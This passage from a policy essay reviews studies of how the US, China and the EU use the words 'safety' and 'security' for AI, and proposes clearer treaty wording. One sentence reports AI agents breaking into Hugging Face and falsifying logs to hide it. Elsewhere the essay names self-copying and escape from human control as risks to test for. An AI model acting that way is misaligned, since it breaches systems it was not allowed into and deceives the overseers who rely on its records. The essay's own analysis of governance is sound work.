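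Many of the technical texts treated AI as a danger to all of humanity, which scholars call *macrosecuritization*. This framing gives rivals a common cause, but nobody governs on behalf of humanity, so it works only if the great powers agree. If they care more about beating each other, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect them to be less cautious and to find agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, one country might bomb another's data centres to stop it from completing a decisive AI system.

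The sample is small, entirely American and chosen by the researchers. A national-security commission would write more about armies than a White House order on domestic policy, so the contrast in the table partly reflects their different jobs. The researchers also studied what people said without tracking what happened to any agreement afterwards, so their preference for risk-based language is a reasonable argument that they have not tested. They think the effect of security language depends mostly on how a government describes the threat and responds to it. That is consistent with the US–China record, where the leaders agreed about nuclear launches while their governments restricted each other's trade.

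### China's vague words at the UN

In *Framing AI at the UN*, a policy brief from the University of Łódź in Poland, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) claim that China is deliberately vague. They collected 794 Chinese-language documents containing speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the United Nations in 2024 and 2025. They sorted passages into seven themes and counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as another theme.

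Of the 412 such overlaps, 40% involved development, 29% governance and 13% security. Only seven, or less than 2%, linked AI with passages about hegemony and the West, and including references to the United States added just one more. At the UN, then, Chinese diplomats mostly present AI as a means of development and seldom as a contest with Washington.

The two researchers are interested in the ambiguity of words such as "fairness", "inclusiveness" and "people-centred development", which China repeats without defining. They believe this helps China win support from developing countries without accepting precise duties. They also note omissions from the speeches, including surveillance at home and ways to enforce any rules.

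The brief gives good evidence that the language is vague, but counting themes can't show that the vagueness is deliberate. Other governments also use vague language, and the brief doesn't compare China with any of them. The American resolution at the UN, for example, defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" with a list of equally broad adjectives. The brief also says little about safety and security, because it has a single category for "security/military" and the Chinese word *anquan* means both. Its numbers are slightly inconsistent, since the text gives 196 passages on hegemony and the West and the table gives 232.

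### Has loose "safety" language lowered military standards?

Vague words may do more damage when engineers and armies rely on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed terms from safety engineering and made them meaningless. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at AI Now, the research institute that criticised the renaming of the British institute.

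A *safety case*, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable. For a protective system, the limit might be one failure in every 1,000 times it is needed. The engineer then has to show that the system meets that target. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to help set the target, and that in other proposals a safety case need only show that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", with no numerical target.

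They have a similar complaint about *red-teaming*. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. An officer who reads that a model has a safety case and has passed red-teaming may wrongly assume that it meets military standards.

The looser meaning also makes safety easier to dismiss, because a speaker can reject the word while still wanting what engineers mean by it. At the Paris summit, Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants, which are reliable largely because of safety engineering.

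Khlaaf and Myers West make a strong case that the terms have changed, but a weaker one that this has lowered military standards. They give examples, such as a Pentagon task force that tested models' general capabilities rather than their fitness for specific uses, but they don't compare decisions from before and after the new terms spread. Armies that fear falling behind might have rushed AI into service whatever the tests were called. They also treat worries about models that undermine human control as speculative. That view has looked less convincing since July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide the break-in.

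The demand for numerical limits is useful, but such limits suit accidents better than attacks, because an enemy may be able to trigger a rare fault at will. A military standard would therefore have to treat safety and security separately even if a diplomatic text did not.

### Can anyone measure the shift in wording?

The word "safe" became rarer in the main summit texts between Bletchley and New Delhi. No published study seems to have measured the same shift across many government documents over several years, though work from 2026 comes close in different ways.

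*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used AI models to sort 883 policy documents by subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 differed mainly on whether to file a text under "Safety & Security" or "National Security". This suggests that the boundary is unclear in the documents themselves, though two human experts might have agreed more often.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) finds that the European Union's texts shifted over time from ethics to legal compliance. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines research papers instead of government documents. It finds that the share of AI safety papers on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025, so safety research has come to look more like security work. The paper links this rise to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and protect,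 so the rise isn't evidence that governments changed the field by changing their vocabulary.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare what surrounds the word "safety" in official texts from the EU, the United States and China, all from 2023 to 2025. They slide a window of 15 words along each text and check which words turn up together more often than chance would predict. Their score for two words *x* and *y* is

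NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means that the words meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together.

| Texts | Word most closely linked to "safety" or *anquan* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | "health" | 0.517 |
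| United States | "robustness" | 0.383 |
| China | 稳定 ("stability") | 0.242 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU certifies products, the United States manages the performance of systems, and China protects social order. They think cooperation fails more because the governments are not addressing the same thing than because they lack goodwill.

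The American result is much less reliable than the table suggests. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, 14 of which also contain "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, a single mention of a word falls in 15 windows, so the finding seems to depend on one sentence in which the two words are next to each other. The European result is far more reliable, since "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". The Chinese result is in between, with "stability" appearing in 135 windows, or roughly nine mentions.

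The choice of documents also matters, because a product law will mention health and Chinese rules on online content will mention stability. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and that three years of documents give only a snapshot. Their broadest claim, that the governments may not be governing the same thing, goes too far. Washington and Beijing understood each other at Lima when they said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Guo and Zhang sensibly advise governments to develop "mechanisms of translation" between their systems instead of assuming that a common word means a common policy.

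### One sentence, rewritten

The three main proposals for clearer wording are to define the words in each text, to agree on a bilingual glossary, or to name the specific danger and avoid both words. A good test for them is the statement in the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both accepted, that "AI should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe".

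With separate definitions, the sentence might become:

> AI should be safe, meaning that it does not cause serious harm by malfunctioning or escaping human control, and secure, meaning that it resists theft, sabotage and manipulation.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, defines AI security and largely sets aside the term's wider sense of national-security strategy. But its definition includes containing "potentially malicious AI agents", which many governments would call safety. Such a definition makes clear where one text draws the line between safety and security, but later texts may draw it differently.

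A bilingual glossary could solve that problem by serving many texts at once:

> AI should be safe (安全, entry 1) and secure (安保, entry 2).

The entries would contain the definitions above in both languages. Nuclear diplomats have shown that governments can agree on such a list, but for AI the work has been unofficial so far. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. According to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they decided that each side would write its own glossary so that the other could see exactly what it meant. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that in February 2025 they proposed another 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions for nine of them.

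Parallel glossaries don't resolve disagreements. If the Chinese entry for "safe" included political stability and the American one didn't, the two sides would still be promising different things, but their negotiators would know that before signing. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the aim was "understanding why we define things differently", as well as agreeing on definitions.

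A sentence that names the danger needs neither word:

> Before a developer releases a general-purpose AI model, its government will ensure that independent experts test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon and whether it can copy itself to other computers without permission.

The table shows how the versions apply to five cases. The same definitions cover the same cases whether they appear in a glossary or in the text, so these two options share a column.

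| Case | Original sentence | "Safe" and "secure" defined | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside computers | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| A terrorist asks a model for help with a virus | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A spy steals a model's weights | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |
| A hospital's model misreads a scan | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
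| A chatbot defends Taiwanese independence | Covered, on a Chinese reading | Not covered | Not covered |

The definitions don't cover the terrorist because a model that answers him is neither malfunctioning nor under attack. Drafters would have to include misuse in the definition of one of the words or add a third word for it. The Bletchley negotiators handled this better elsewhere in their text, where they warned of harm "either deliberate or unintentional", a phrase quoted in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. That wording covers both kinds of harm without relying on either of the defined words.

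Naming the dangers makes the promise clearest and easiest to translate, because it avoids the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". But it covers only the dangers the drafters thought of, and fewer governments would sign. Almost any government can endorse "safe" AI, but this wording commits each of them to arranging tests, and some would refuse or say they lacked the experts. It also doesn't specify which test results should stop a release, the question that the Seoul ministers' missing thresholds were meant to answer.

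Drafters can use broad words in one part of a document and specific words in another. Broad words do little harm in a preamble, where nobody has to act on them, and may bring in states that would otherwise stay away. The commitments that follow should name the danger and the required action. Where that isn't possible, drafters should define the terms in every language the parties will use.

The planned incident channel between the United States and China would be a good place to start. If its rules listed an escaped model, a stolen model and an intrusion by an AI agent as reasons to call, an official on duty could report any of them without first deciding whether it was a safety or security issue.
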